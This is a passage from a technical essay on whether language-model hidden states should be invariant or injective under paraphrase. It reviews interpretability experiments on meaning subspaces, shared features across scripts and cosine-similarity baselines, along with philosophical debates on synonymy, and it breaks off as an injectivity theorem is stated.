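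The best-of-100 scores overstate how much the model can recover in practice, because picking the closest attempt requires the original. With a single attempt at reconstructing human-written text, the model recovered little more than the paraphrase already contained. Language models choose fairly predictable words, so a trained model can guess many of them from the content. People's word choices are harder to guess, so a map that merges paraphrases destroys more information when a person wrote the text.

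A better model might recover more of the original wording, and a paraphrase isn't the same as an exactly invariant vector. But recovering the wording from an invariant vector would be harder in one respect, because such a vector contains no trace of the original's phrases or of a paraphraser's habits. A paraphrase can keep some of those phrases, and the trained model can learn the paraphraser's habits and undo them.

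### The auditor's argument

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a loan-screening model reacts to the applicant's dialect. Two applicants state the same facts, one in standard English and one in a regional dialect, and the model accepts only one of them. If the auditor examines a representation that gives both applications the same vector, that vector can't explain the different decisions. The auditor can conclude that something outside the vector made the difference, but can't find out what it was from the vector.

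In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, some models counted a list of repeated words wrongly when spaces separated the words but correctly when commas did. The two lists have the same meaning, so a paraphrase-invariant representation would not record which separator was used, even though the separator changed the answer.

This argument is weaker if the model decides from the invariant vector alone, because both applicants then get the same decision and the auditor has no reaction to dialect to find. The danger arises when the model can access the wording by another route and the auditor examines only the invariant part. Near-invariance creates a similar danger, because the model may use a difference too small for the auditor's instruments to detect.

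Defenders of invariance can reply that a system could keep the exact text in a separate store, which would take up far less space than the hidden states. A search engine already does this if it finds a document by its vector and then quotes from the saved file. A language model could likewise retrieve the word "physician" from its store when someone asked it to repeat the sentence.

This reply works for quotation, but it changes what the invariance side is defending. The vector and the stored text together differ for any two different texts, so the system as a whole is injective and only the vector is invariant. The reply is less convincing for register and implicature. A model that needs them to predict almost every next word would have to consult the stored text at almost every step, so its predictions would depend on the wording throughout.

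The auditor can also use the store to run the model on both applications, or on many such pairs, and compare the decisions. This comparison can reveal that the wording matters, even if the auditor can't see inside the model. It can't show where the wording affected the computation, because the saved text is the same whether the model used the dialect or ignored it. To trace the effect, the auditor needs internal states that differ between the two applications, and then has to establish that the model used the difference.

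## The view that only part of the representation should be invariant

A model's hidden state could keep a sentence's wording while part of that state stays the same across paraphrases. The same model could then serve both a search engine and a program that quotes sentences. The part that stays the same could be a subspace (the span of a chosen set of directions in the vector space), a set of learned features, or a readout (any function of the state).

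As in the toy map, the definitions allow the whole vector to be injective while a projection P of it is exactly invariant, as long as P removes every difference between the vectors of paraphrases.

Every injective map has an invariant readout. However one defines sameness of meaning, a text's paraphrase class is a function of the text, and because f is injective, every function of the text is also a function of f(x). A readout that returns the class is therefore exactly invariant, even if the model is untrained. The view that only part of the representation should be invariant makes a claim about trained models only if it restricts what counts as a part, for example by requiring that the part be linear or that the model use it.

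Exact invariance is much harder to achieve with a linear part, because a single P has to remove the difference between every text and each of its paraphrases. Each state of Llama-3.1-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers. If a collection of paraphrases contains 4,096 linearly independent differences, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, the only linear P that removes them all sends every vector to zero. A large collection could easily contain that many. Researchers therefore look for a part that is nearly invariant, or for a different part around each sentence.

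### Finding the directions

Dasgupta and colleagues fit a separate subspace around each starting sentence, or anchor. One anchor is "What is the official language of France?", with the paraphrase "Which language holds official status in France?". They also use texts with a changed meaning, some on the same topic ("What is the national currency of France?") and others on a different one ("What is the longest river in South America?"). The method has five steps.

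1. Compute the last-token state of every text at one layer.
2. Subtract the anchor's state from each of the others. This gives one set of difference vectors for the paraphrases and another for the changed meanings.
3. Turn each set into a covariance matrix by averaging the products ΔzΔzᵀ, where Δz is a difference vector. Call the matrices S_para and S_change. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀSv is the average squared distance that the texts in the set move along v.
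4. Find the directions with the largest ratio of vᵀS_change v to vᵀS_para v. They are solutions of S_change v = λ S_para v, which is called a generalized eigenvalue problem, and λ is the ratio.
5. Keep the 32 directions with the largest ratios and project the state onto the subspace they span. Whatever the projection removes is the remainder, which should contain the wording.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions S_para = diag(4, 0.1) and S_change = diag(5, 3), where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

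| Coordinate | Squared movement, paraphrases | Squared movement, changed meanings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Second | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |

If we keep one direction, the method selects the second coordinate, so it projects the vector (2, 1) to (0, 1). Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, would select the first coordinate whether we applied it to the paraphrases or to the changed meanings. A contrastive version of PCA finds directions with large values of S_change − αS_para. It selects the first coordinate if α is below about 0.51 and the second if α is above that, so the result depends on α, which someone has to choose.

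In the example, changes of meaning move the state more along the first coordinate than along the second, and dropping the first coordinate discards five eighths of their squared movement. The projection removes most of the effect of wording, but it also discards a lot of information about meaning.

### Swapping parts of the state

Dasgupta and colleagues built 1,400 groups of synthetic sentences, each with an anchor, 20 paraphrases and 20 texts with changed meanings, for 57,400 sentences in all. They used half of the paraphrases and half of the changed texts to find the directions, and kept the rest for testing. They did this for nine models with between 4 and 16 billion parameters.

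To test whether the directions affect what a model does, they replaced one part of the anchor's state with the same part from another text, the donor, and ran the remaining layers. They used the KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The table gives the range across the nine models.

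| Donor | Replacing the kept part | Replacing the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.15 |
| A changed meaning, same group | 0.34–0.43 | 0.11–0.14 |
| A text from another group | 0.97–0.99 | 0.01–0.11 |

The middle column is the main evidence for the compromise. Replacing the anchor's kept part with that of a paraphrase hardly changes the output, but replacing it with that of a text with a different meaning changes it a lot.

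But the method selects directions along which paraphrases move little, so a paraphrase swap barely changes the kept part. In the two-dimensional example, the average squared change would be 0.1 for a paraphrase and 3 for a changed meaning. A bigger change to the state usually has a bigger effect on the output, whatever its direction. The experiment has no control that moves the state equally far in random directions, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of meaning.

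The number of directions is also puzzling. S_change is built from only ten difference vectors, so it is zero along every direction perpendicular to all ten. At most ten directions in any solution can therefore have a ratio above zero, which would make the other 22 arbitrary unless the code does something the paper doesn't describe. This may not matter much for the swaps, since Dasgupta and colleagues got nearly the same results with 1, 10 and 32 directions. But if one direction is enough, the experiment gives little evidence for a whole subspace of meaning.

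Large ratios on the sentences used for fitting aren't evidence either. Ten paraphrases can vary along at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions, so there is almost always some direction along which a changed text moves and none of the paraphrases do. The ratio there would be infinite if the researchers didn't add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They would get huge ratios even if they shuffled the labels, so that some paraphrases counted as changed meanings and some changed meanings counted as paraphrases. Only the tests on held-out sentences count as evidence, and the swaps use held-out sentences.

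Those sentences still come from the same groups, though. To choose which group's subspace to use for a new sentence, one already has to know roughly what the sentence is about.

The last column raises a different problem. Replacing the remainder with a paraphrase's changes the output about three times as much as replacing the kept part does. The compromise predicts this, because the next word often depends on the wording. But taking the remainder from a donor with a changed meaning has about the same effect. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the remainder probably mixes wording with leftover meaning, as it does in the two-dimensional example. It's harder to explain why a donor from another group, which should differ in both wording and meaning, had less effect than a paraphrase, though they report that result for only three groups.

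### One set of directions for all sentences

In a later study, *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) learned one set of 256 directions for each of seven models and used it for all sentences, instead of fitting a new subspace for every group. Zhong also worked on the earlier study. The training data again had 1,400 groups, with about 64,000 sentences mostly written by a language model. The loss rewards directions when at most 32 of them can reconstruct a change of meaning, and penalizes any movement of paraphrases along them.

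They then took the squared movement along these directions when a sentence's meaning changed and divided it by the squared movement when the sentence was paraphrased. On held-out sentences, the ratio was between 1.05 and 2.05, depending on the model. It was 0.58 to 0.93 for principal components and 0.57 to 0.86 for random directions.

The figure for random directions is the most informative, because random directions sample the whole state evenly. A ratio below 1 means that paraphrases moved the last-token state further than changes of meaning did, so the whole state is not near-invariant on these sentences. The sentences are a hard test, though. One anchor asks how battery storage "is characterized in renewable energy". A changed version replaces "battery" with "capacitor", while a paraphrase begins "What's the deal with battery storage". The model also uses the state at the end of a text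 to predict the next word, which may depend more on the style of the question than on the type of storage.

The learned directions reverse the order, though only barely in DeepSeek's model, where the ratio was 1.05. They also reverse it on 284 groups that Ahtesham and Zhong left out of training, except in DeepSeek's model, where the ratio was 0.96. The highest ratio on those groups was 1.76.

The ratios behind the average differ widely by kind of change. Negating a sentence gave ratios from 1.7 to 4.8 in four models. Replacing one thing with another, as in "whales" for "dolphins", gave only 0.49 to 0.58 in the same models. A paraphrase therefore moved the state more than such a replacement did, even along directions that are supposed to be insensitive to wording. A system that relied on these directions could easily confuse a question about dolphins with one about whales.

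The depth at which the separation is strongest also varies. In Llama, the ratio was 1.83 at layer 4 and 1.91 at layer 8, and it stayed above 1 through the last layer. In Falcon, it rose from 1.31 at layer 4 to 1.91 at layer 12, then fell to about 1.05 at layer 28. Gemma's ratio was 14 at layer 4, but only because paraphrases hardly moved the state along the learned directions there, and Ahtesham and Zhong don't treat this as a sign of better structure. Dasgupta and colleagues found the strongest separation in the middle and later layers. Neither study found a single layer at which models discard the wording.

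Ahtesham and Zhong's intervention controls for the size of the change to the state, unlike the earlier swaps. For 500 pairs of an anchor and a text with a changed meaning, they approximated the difference between the two states with up to 32 learned directions. They subtracted this approximation from the changed text's state and measured how far the model's predictions moved toward those for the anchor. A score of 0 means no progress and 1 a complete match. The median score was between 0.07 and 0.29, depending on the model. Changes of equal size along other learned directions scored within 0.01 of zero.

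So the effect depends on the direction as well as the size. But subtracting any good approximation of the difference between two states should move one toward the other, whether or not the approximation uses directions that ignore wording. Principal components reconstruct the differences almost as well as the learned directions, but the intervention didn't include them. The result shows that the learned directions affect the output, but not that training them to ignore paraphrases caused the effect.

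Ahtesham and Zhong ran a retrieval test, which is closer to practical use. For each held-out paraphrase, they found the nearest of the 1,400 anchors and counted a success if it was that paraphrase's own anchor.

| Vector | Correct anchor found, range over seven models |
|---|---|
| Full last-token state (2,048 to 4,096 numbers) | 29–44% |
| 256 learned directions | 29–46% |
| 256 learned directions, reweighted for each sentence | 23–37% |
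| 256 principal components | 20–29% |

Guessing would find the right anchor less than 0.1% of the time, so the search's success rate shows that paraphrases lie fairly close together. But most paraphrases were closer to some other anchor than to their own. Some of those other anchors were about the same topic, which makes the task harder. Success also depended heavily on the type of paraphrase. With Mistral's full state, the search found the right anchor for 70% of formal paraphrases but only 29% of wordy ones. The learned directions did better than the full state in only two of the seven models, although they use far fewer numbers.

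The reweighted version adjusts the strength of each direction for each sentence. This improved the ratio between changed meanings and paraphrases in every model, but made retrieval worse, partly because a sentence and its paraphrase are measured on different scales. Fitting an invariant part closely to each sentence seems to make it less useful for comparing sentences, which is what most people want it for.

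### Features shared across scripts

The invariant part could also be a set of features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person could recognize. If the features represent meaning, paraphrases should activate many of the same ones.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting a sentence from one alphabet to the other keeps its words and meaning, but the two versions share no tokens under the models' tokenizer. Karne used five of Google's Gemma 3 models and autoencoders with 65,536 features, took the features active at the last token of each sentence, and divided the number active in both sentences by the number active in either. Identical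 sets score 1 and sets with no overlap score 0.

| Pair of sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in the two alphabets | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same language and alphabet | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different Serbian alphabets | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same language and alphabet | 0.28 |
| Unrelated, different Serbian alphabets | 0.28 |
| Unrelated, one Serbian and one English | 0.19 |

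If both sentences activate the same number of features, a score of 0.54 means they share about 70% of them, and a score of 0.28 means they share about 44%. Much of the overlap between paraphrases therefore also occurs between unrelated sentences, perhaps because some features respond to almost any Serbian text.

Karne argues that the features put meaning ahead of spelling, because a change of alphabet alters them less than a paraphrase does. The gap between 0.58 and 0.54 is small for a test with 30 sets of sentences. It is more convincing that a paraphrase in the other alphabet scores well above an unrelated sentence, even though it shares no tokens with the original. But script invariance is only partial, since features that ignored spelling completely would score 1 for the same sentence in two alphabets. Features that tracked only the topic could also produce much of the same pattern, because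 paraphrases share a topic while unrelated sentences don't.

Larger models separated the cases more clearly. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap for the same sentence in two alphabets rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap for unrelated sentences in different alphabets fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The overlap for paraphrases in different alphabets stayed between 0.47 and 0.49. Karne suggests that larger models get better at recognizing the same content across alphabets but also become more sensitive to exact wording. The study covers only Gemma models and one autoencoder setting, and it doesn't test whether the models use the shared features.

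### Cosine similarity needs a baseline

Studies of whether different languages share representations often compare whole states instead of features. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, averages the hidden states of an English prompt and of its translation at every layer, then computes the cosine similarity of the two averages. It treats this similarity as a robust measure of whether the two prompts align in meaning. But in many models two unrelated texts score nearly 0.95, so a score of 0.95 is not strong evidence of a shared representation.

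*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states in models from five families. The average was above 0.85 in the middle layers of every model tested, and 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3 models. This tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions is called anisotropy.

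Mamba, a language model that compresses the text into a running state instead of looking back at earlier positions, is a more extreme case. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares its final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, pizza and quantum mechanics. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.9999, compared with 0.453 when the researchers averaged the model's outputs over all positions instead. A test that compared only the final states of paraphrases would have found almost perfect invariance, even though those states barely distinguish unrelated sentences.

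This happens when every vector contains the same large component. In the invented example below, that component is the 10 at the start of each vector.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the original | Cosine after subtracting (10, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | (10, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated text | (10, 0, 1) | 0.990 | 0 |

The raw cosines differ by less than 0.01, even though the paraphrase is much closer to the original in the two coordinates that vary. Mean-centering, which subtracts the average vector of a large and varied set of texts, here (10, 0, 0), makes the difference visible. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses mean-centering because random pairs had an average cosine of at least 0.74 in every layer of the three models studied, and at least 0.94 in one of them.

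The other common correction is to subtract a baseline, the average cosine of unrelated pairs. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses it to find out whether questions that mix English with another language are closer to their English versions or to their versions in the other language. Unrelated questions had average cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models, so the researchers computed a separate baseline for every model and layer. One can also divide the remainder by 1 minus the baseline, so that identical directions score 1 and typical unrelated pairs score 0. In the example, this gives the paraphrase 0.8 again.

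Each layer needs its own baseline because anisotropy changes with depth. In four of the five families in *A Systematic Comparison*, the cosine between random pairs rises quickly after the first layers, stays high through the middle and drops sharply in the last two. A plot of raw cosines across languages could therefore appear to show the languages converging on a shared representation in the middle of the model and separating again at the end, even if the pairs weren't translations.

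Neither correction removes everything unrelated to meaning. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* also found that programs in two programming languages had less similar vectors when their lengths differed more, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.49 in absolute value. If paraphrases are closer in length than unrelated pairs, some of their similarity may come from length alone, so the unrelated pairs should be chosen to have similar length differences.

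Comparing paraphrases with unrelated texts is also a weak test, because a vector that encoded only the topic would place paraphrases closer together than random pairs. A stricter test uses texts on the same topic that differ by a word or two, enough to change the meaning. Ahtesham and Zhong's data included many such texts, and in that data the whole last-token state changed more for a paraphrase than for a change of meaning.

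## Whether sameness of meaning is well enough defined to be built in

An exactly invariant map can merge paraphrases and nothing else only if paraphrase is an equivalence relation. We have assumed so far that it is. Reflexivity (every text paraphrases itself) can safely be assumed, but symmetry (if x paraphrases y, then y paraphrases x) and transitivity (if x paraphrases y and y paraphrases z, then x paraphrases z) can fail.

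Entailment, the relation between the sentence pairs that worked best in Gao and colleagues' training, is not symmetric. "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes" and "Maharani serves seafood dishes" both entail "Maharani serves food". A map that gave the two sentences in every entailment pair the same vector would therefore also give the vegetarian and seafood sentences the same vector. Training only pulls the vectors in each pair closer together, so it need not make them identical.

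### A chain of rewordings

Transitivity causes more trouble, because small differences add up. The table gives an invented chain of six sentences, each with a single number as its vector.

| | Sentence | Exactly invariant map | Near-invariant map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The restaurant is packed tonight. | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The restaurant is very busy tonight. | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | The restaurant is busy tonight. | 0 | 0.2 |
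| 4 | The restaurant is fairly busy tonight. | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | The restaurant has a fair number of customers tonight. | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | The restaurant has some customers tonight. | 0 | 0.5 |

Many readers would accept each sentence as a rewording of the one above it. Few would accept the last as a rewording of the first, since someone hoping for a table might go after reading one but not the other. If f is exactly invariant under the readers' standard, then f(1) = f(2), f(2) = f(3) and so on, which gives all six sentences the same vector.

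Linguists' examples also form chains. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) lists 25 kinds of change that produce "quasi-paraphrases", sentences that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. It pairs "Google bought YouTube" with both "YouTube was sold to Google" and "Google is in talks to buy YouTube". An exactly invariant map would have to give the completed sale and the negotiation the same vector.

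Two people judged ten sentence pairs for almost every kind of change. On average, they accepted 95% of the synonym substitutions and 85% of the changes between active and passive. They accepted 70% of the pairs in which an event replaced the action that might lead to it, as in the YouTube example. Their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so the standard varies somewhat from person to person. They also accepted 95% of the approximate numbers, such as "about 25" for "at least 23", although enough substitutions of that kind would turn 23 into any other number.

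A defender of exact invariance could cut the chain, putting sentences 1 to 3 in one class and 4 to 6 in another. This restores transitivity, but "busy" and "fairly busy" then get different vectors, although they seem no further apart in meaning than "very busy" and "busy". Any other cut has the same problem.

The chain also limits how consistent a model can be. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question differs between the two ends, it must change between at least one pair of neighbors. Even a perfect classifier will therefore give different answers to the two sentences in some accepted paraphrase pair.

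Making only part of the representation invariant doesn't help. If a projection P gives neighbors in the chain the same value, it gives all six sentences the same value.

The near-invariant map in the table avoids this. If only neighbors count as paraphrases and ε is 0.1, every pair of paraphrases is within ε and every other pair is at least 0.2 apart, so the map meets both of Dasgupta and colleagues' conditions. The distance from the first sentence grows along the chain, as the difference in meaning does.

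But a nearly invariant map can't always keep the toy map's wide gap, which put different meanings at least 100 times as far apart as paraphrases. Suppose x paraphrases y and y paraphrases z, but x doesn't paraphrase z. The distances from x to y and from y to z are each at most ε, so by the triangle inequality x and z are at most 2ε apart. A single failure of transitivity therefore guarantees that some texts with different meanings are at most twice as far apart as paraphrases are allowed to be, and no amount of training can produce a factor of 100 on a set of sentences that includes them.

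### Whether exact synonymy exists

The chain arises because readers tolerate small differences in meaning. If "means the same" requires an exact match, the relation is transitive, and "packed" and "very busy" aren't synonyms. Philosophers have disagreed about whether such a relation makes sense, and whether any two different expressions ever have exactly the same meaning.

Two names can refer to the same thing and still differ in meaning. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, repeats an example from Gottlob Frege. The Evening Star and the Morning Star are both the planet Venus, but astronomers had to discover this, so the two names must differ in meaning. Frege called what differs "sense". A map that merged texts whenever they were about the same things would merge "the Evening Star is the Morning Star", which states the discovery, with "the Evening Star is the Evening Star", which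 is trivial.

Quine looks for a definition of the stricter relation, the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried man" that makes "No bachelor is married" true by virtue of its meaning. He doesn't require the words to share associations or poetic quality, since he thinks no two expressions match in that way. Dictionaries don't explain the stricter relation, because a lexicographer only reports which words people already use as synonyms.

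Quine then considers interchangeability, the proposal that two expressions are synonymous if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. One counterexample is "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters", which becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor". He suggests setting such cases aside by treating a quotation as a single word.

How well the remaining test works depends on how much the language can express. Suppose that all creatures with hearts have kidneys, and vice versa. In a language that only describes how things are, swapping "creature with a heart" for "creature with a kidney" never makes a true sentence false, so the two phrases pass the test for synonymy. Adding "necessarily" to the language lets the test distinguish them, because a creature with a heart necessarily has a heart but doesn't necessarily have a kidney. Quine objects that "necessarily", in the sense required,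 applies only to statements that are true because of their meaning, so anyone who understands the word already has the notion that the test was supposed to explain.

He finds a similar problem in Rudolf Carnap's proposal that a statement is true by meaning if it holds under every assignment of truth and falsity to the language's simplest sentences. Some assignments make "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" both true, and one can exclude them only by already knowing what "bachelor" means.

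This circle matters less to an engineer than to Quine, because people can supply the paraphrase pairs a training set needs without defining synonymy. Quine grants that, for most purposes, terms that apply to the same things are as close to synonymous as anyone needs. But his argument shows that interchangeability means nothing until someone specifies which contexts count, and an engineer has to specify them too.

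If synonyms must be interchangeable in every context, a familiar argument about reports of belief rules out nearly every pair of words. Presumably, nobody doubts that whoever believes Ann is a doctor believes Ann is a doctor. Replacing the last "doctor" with "physician" probably makes this sentence false, because someone may well wonder whether everyone who believes Ann is a doctor believes she is a physician. Requiring synonymous sentences to have the same structure doesn't help, since these two already do. One could construct a similar example for almost any pair of words.

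In *On Likeness of Meaning*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed giving up sameness of meaning. According to *A reconception of meaning*, a 1993 article, he replaced it with likeness of meaning, which depends on how far one expression can stand in for another in the relevant contexts. On this view, no two different expressions are exactly alike in meaning. The article rejects his proof of this on the ground that it amounts to using quotation as a test, which Goodman refuses to do. It proposes allowing quotation, partly because this makes it possible to compare expressions from different languages.

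A language model can't set quotation aside as Quine did, because any text may be followed by a request to repeat it word for word. Likeness of meaning also comes in degrees, as distances between representations do, so it suits near-invariance better than exact invariance.

Some linguists go as far as Goodman. Bhagat and Hovy quote Eve Clark's view that "Every two forms (in language) contrast in meaning." Their example is a school whose buses "seat" or "cram in" 40 students. Both verbs describe the same situation, but "cram in" also implies criticism. Bhagat and Hovy still count the sentences as quasi-paraphrases.

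If Clark is right, every class of exact synonyms contains a single text, and exact invariance imposes no constraint. If the standard is loose enough to admit "cram in", chains become possible. Exact invariance needs a standard that prevents these chains but still counts some different texts as synonyms.

### The defense of synonymy

Grice and Strawson argue in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that Quine is unreasonable to demand an explanation of synonymy that uses no related term, such as "necessary" or "self-contradictory". They reply that few people would call "morally wrong" senseless just because nobody can define it without words like "blameworthy".

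Grice and Strawson also point out that if "means the same as" made no sense, nobody could call a translation correct or incorrect. It would not even make sense to say that a sentence has a meaning. If a sentence has a meaning, people can ask what it means, and two sentences are synonymous if every true answer for one is also a true answer for the other. They don't claim that this definition clarifies anything, only that sentence meaning and synonymy either both make sense or neither does.

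Their other argument is that people can teach these distinctions informally. If someone says that a neighbor's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a listener won't believe it, but would have to if the child explained the theory. If someone says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that this is literally true, the listener doesn't know what to believe. People who have learned the difference between these two cases can apply it to new cases and mostly agree on how to classify them, which suggests that the difference is real.

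This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks talk of synonymy is nonsense. But Grice and Strawson also say that a distinction can have unclear cases without being illusory, whereas exact invariance requires a consistent decision about every pair of texts. Agreeing that "bachelor" means "unmarried man" and that "packed" doesn't mean "has some customers" doesn't settle the cases in the middle of the chain.

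### What different working definitions merge

An exact standard of sameness is easy to construct. Let g be any function of a text, such as its number of words or its answer to some question, and count two texts x and y as the same when g(x) = g(y). This relation is always reflexive, symmetric and transitive, because equality is. The table compares three working definitions by whether they put a pair of texts in the same class.

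| Pair of texts | Each entails the other | Same probabilities for every continuation | Same answer to "Does Maharani serve vegetarian food?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes" and its passive | same | different | same |
| "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes" and "Maharani serves vegetarian and seafood dishes" | different | different | same |
| "Two plus two is four" and "There is no largest prime number" | same | different | same |

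*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) groups a model's answers to a prompt by whether they entail each other, to detect topics on which the model's opinions are suspiciously uniform. In logic, mutual entailment is transitive, but it is also coarse. A statement that can't be false follows from anything, so all the truths of arithmetic entail each other and fall into one class.

In practice, Min and colleagues use a language model to judge which answers entail each other, and a lenient judge can again produce a chain in which each answer matches the next but the first doesn't match the last. Suppose it matches "packed" with "very busy" and "very busy" with "busy", but not "packed" with "busy". A procedure that compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group will put all three in one group if it starts from "very busy", but in two groups if it starts from "packed".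 The classes then depend partly on the order of the answers.

The definition in terms of continuations comes from Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*. They represent a text s by the scores a model gives to everything that could follow it. The score M(t | s) of a continuation t is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. If a continuation has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.32, its score is the square root of 0.16, or 0.4. Two texts have the same representation if each possible continuation gets the same score after one as after the other.

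Hardly any texts are equivalent if equivalence requires exactly the same scores for all continuations. Nazir and colleagues showed that a model's next-token probabilities normally determine its final last-token state. If that state is different for every text, no two texts have the same scores, so every class contains a single text.

Liu and colleagues therefore measure a distance between two texts, u and v. They sample 20 continuations from each text and average |log M(t | u) − log M(t | v)| over them. A continuation that scores 0.4 after one text and 0.3 after the other contributes about 0.29. On seven tests of sentence similarity, the average rank correlation between human ratings and distances from the model Falcon-7B was 65.7 out of 100. It was only 22.4 when they used just the next-token probabilities, partly because common words such as "The" can follow almost anything. A version of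 Gao and colleagues' embeddings scored 76.3. So the distance roughly follows human judgments without any training on paraphrases, but it is only a form of near-invariance.

The easiest standard to build in treats two texts as the same when they lead to the same answer on a task, and it also merges the most texts. The question about Maharani, for example, puts every text that doesn't mention the restaurant into one class. Adding questions can only split classes, and adding "What was the exact wording?" puts every text in its own class. Bhagat and Hovy likewise expect the usefulness of a paraphrase to depend on the application.

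### Sequences that reach the same state

Some artificial settings have an exact standard for sameness of meaning that doesn't depend on a model or a judge. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for every state and token. One example is an elevator that starts on floor 1 of a four-storey building, with the tokens U for up and D for down. Moving above floor 4 or below floor 1 is invalid.

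| Moves so far | Floor | Valid next moves | Is UU valid next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | U, D | yes |
| UUD | 2 | U, D | yes |
| UU | 3 | U, D | no |

U and UUD serve as paraphrases because exactly the same continuations are valid after both. The sequence UU allows the same next moves as these two, but differs from them in whether another UU can follow. A test that looked only one move ahead would miss this difference.

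Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, base two tests on this idea. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as U and UUD. It samples continuations that the model accepts after one sequence and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if every continuation passes and 0 if any fails.

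The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states, such as U and UU, and finds the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the right sequence. Precision is the share of the continuations distinguishing the two sequences under the model that also distinguish the true states.

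A model that accepts every move passes the compression test on U and UUD but has zero recall on U and UU, much as a constant map keeps paraphrases together but fails to separate sentences with different meanings. A model that counts only upward moves correctly distinguishes U from UU, but it fails the compression test because it treats UUD as floor 3 and rejects UU as a continuation.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. They also tested two existing models that predict moves in the board game Othello.

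| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the usual test, the top prediction of all three taxi models was a legal turn almost every time. The model trained on random routes separated different states almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. When the comparison went only one move ahead, its compression score, which measures how often it treats such routes alike, was 1.

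The failures had practical effects. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one in ten of each model's chosen turns with a random legal turn, the model trained on shortest routes completed a valid route 8% of the time, while the model trained on random routes always did. Random routes also contain many more unusual positions, so the training data could explain both that model's better scores and its better handling of detours.

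The closest test to ordinary paraphrase used puzzles about seating three people. In three seats, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3". GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. The other seven language models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. (Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40%, but their results list 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.)

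These scores understate the models' consistency, because a pair fails if even one of up to five sampled continuations disagrees. If GPT-4 gave matching verdicts on 73% of continuations, each independent of the others, all five would match about 21% of the time. Some mismatches may also come from chance variation in the model's reasoning. The models are all more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

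None of these tests requires two sequences to have the same vector. The Othello model trained on synthetic games could have a different last-token state for every game and still score 0.98 on compression, as long as its later computation treats games with the same position alike.

The standard is exact only because it restricts what can follow. If a passenger could ask the elevator to list its moves so far, U and UUD would require different replies and no longer be equivalent.

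### Which demands for invariance survive

A designer can still require exact invariance relative to a stated list of questions. This requirement is clear, and one can check whether a map meets it. But a map built for one list may discard information needed to answer the questions on another. If the list includes a request for the exact wording, a map must be injective to keep enough information to answer it.

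It is unreasonable to require the whole vector, or a part of it, to stay exactly the same under every change that people accept as a paraphrase. The map would then have to assign the same value to texts that the same people regard as different in meaning.

Requiring near-invariance is reasonable if the distance between representations can grow gradually with the difference in meaning. Graded human ratings are then a fairer test of a map than a single cutoff between paraphrases and other texts.

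One can also require a model to behave the same way after texts that are equivalent for some purpose, as Vafa and colleagues do with routes that lead to the same intersection. This requirement doesn't conflict with injectivity, because a model can represent the routes differently and still predict the same valid turns from that intersection.

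## What has been proved and measured about injectivity in language models

Nikolaou and colleagues proved an injectivity theorem for language models whose parameters, the numbers that training changes step by step, start out random. The proof appears in their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

### The theorem

Let θ be the list of all the parameters, and let r(s; θ) be the last-token state that the final layer computes for a token sequence s. The theorem states that after training, with probability one,

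r(s; θ) ≠ r(t; θ) for all different sequences s and t up to the model's maximum length.

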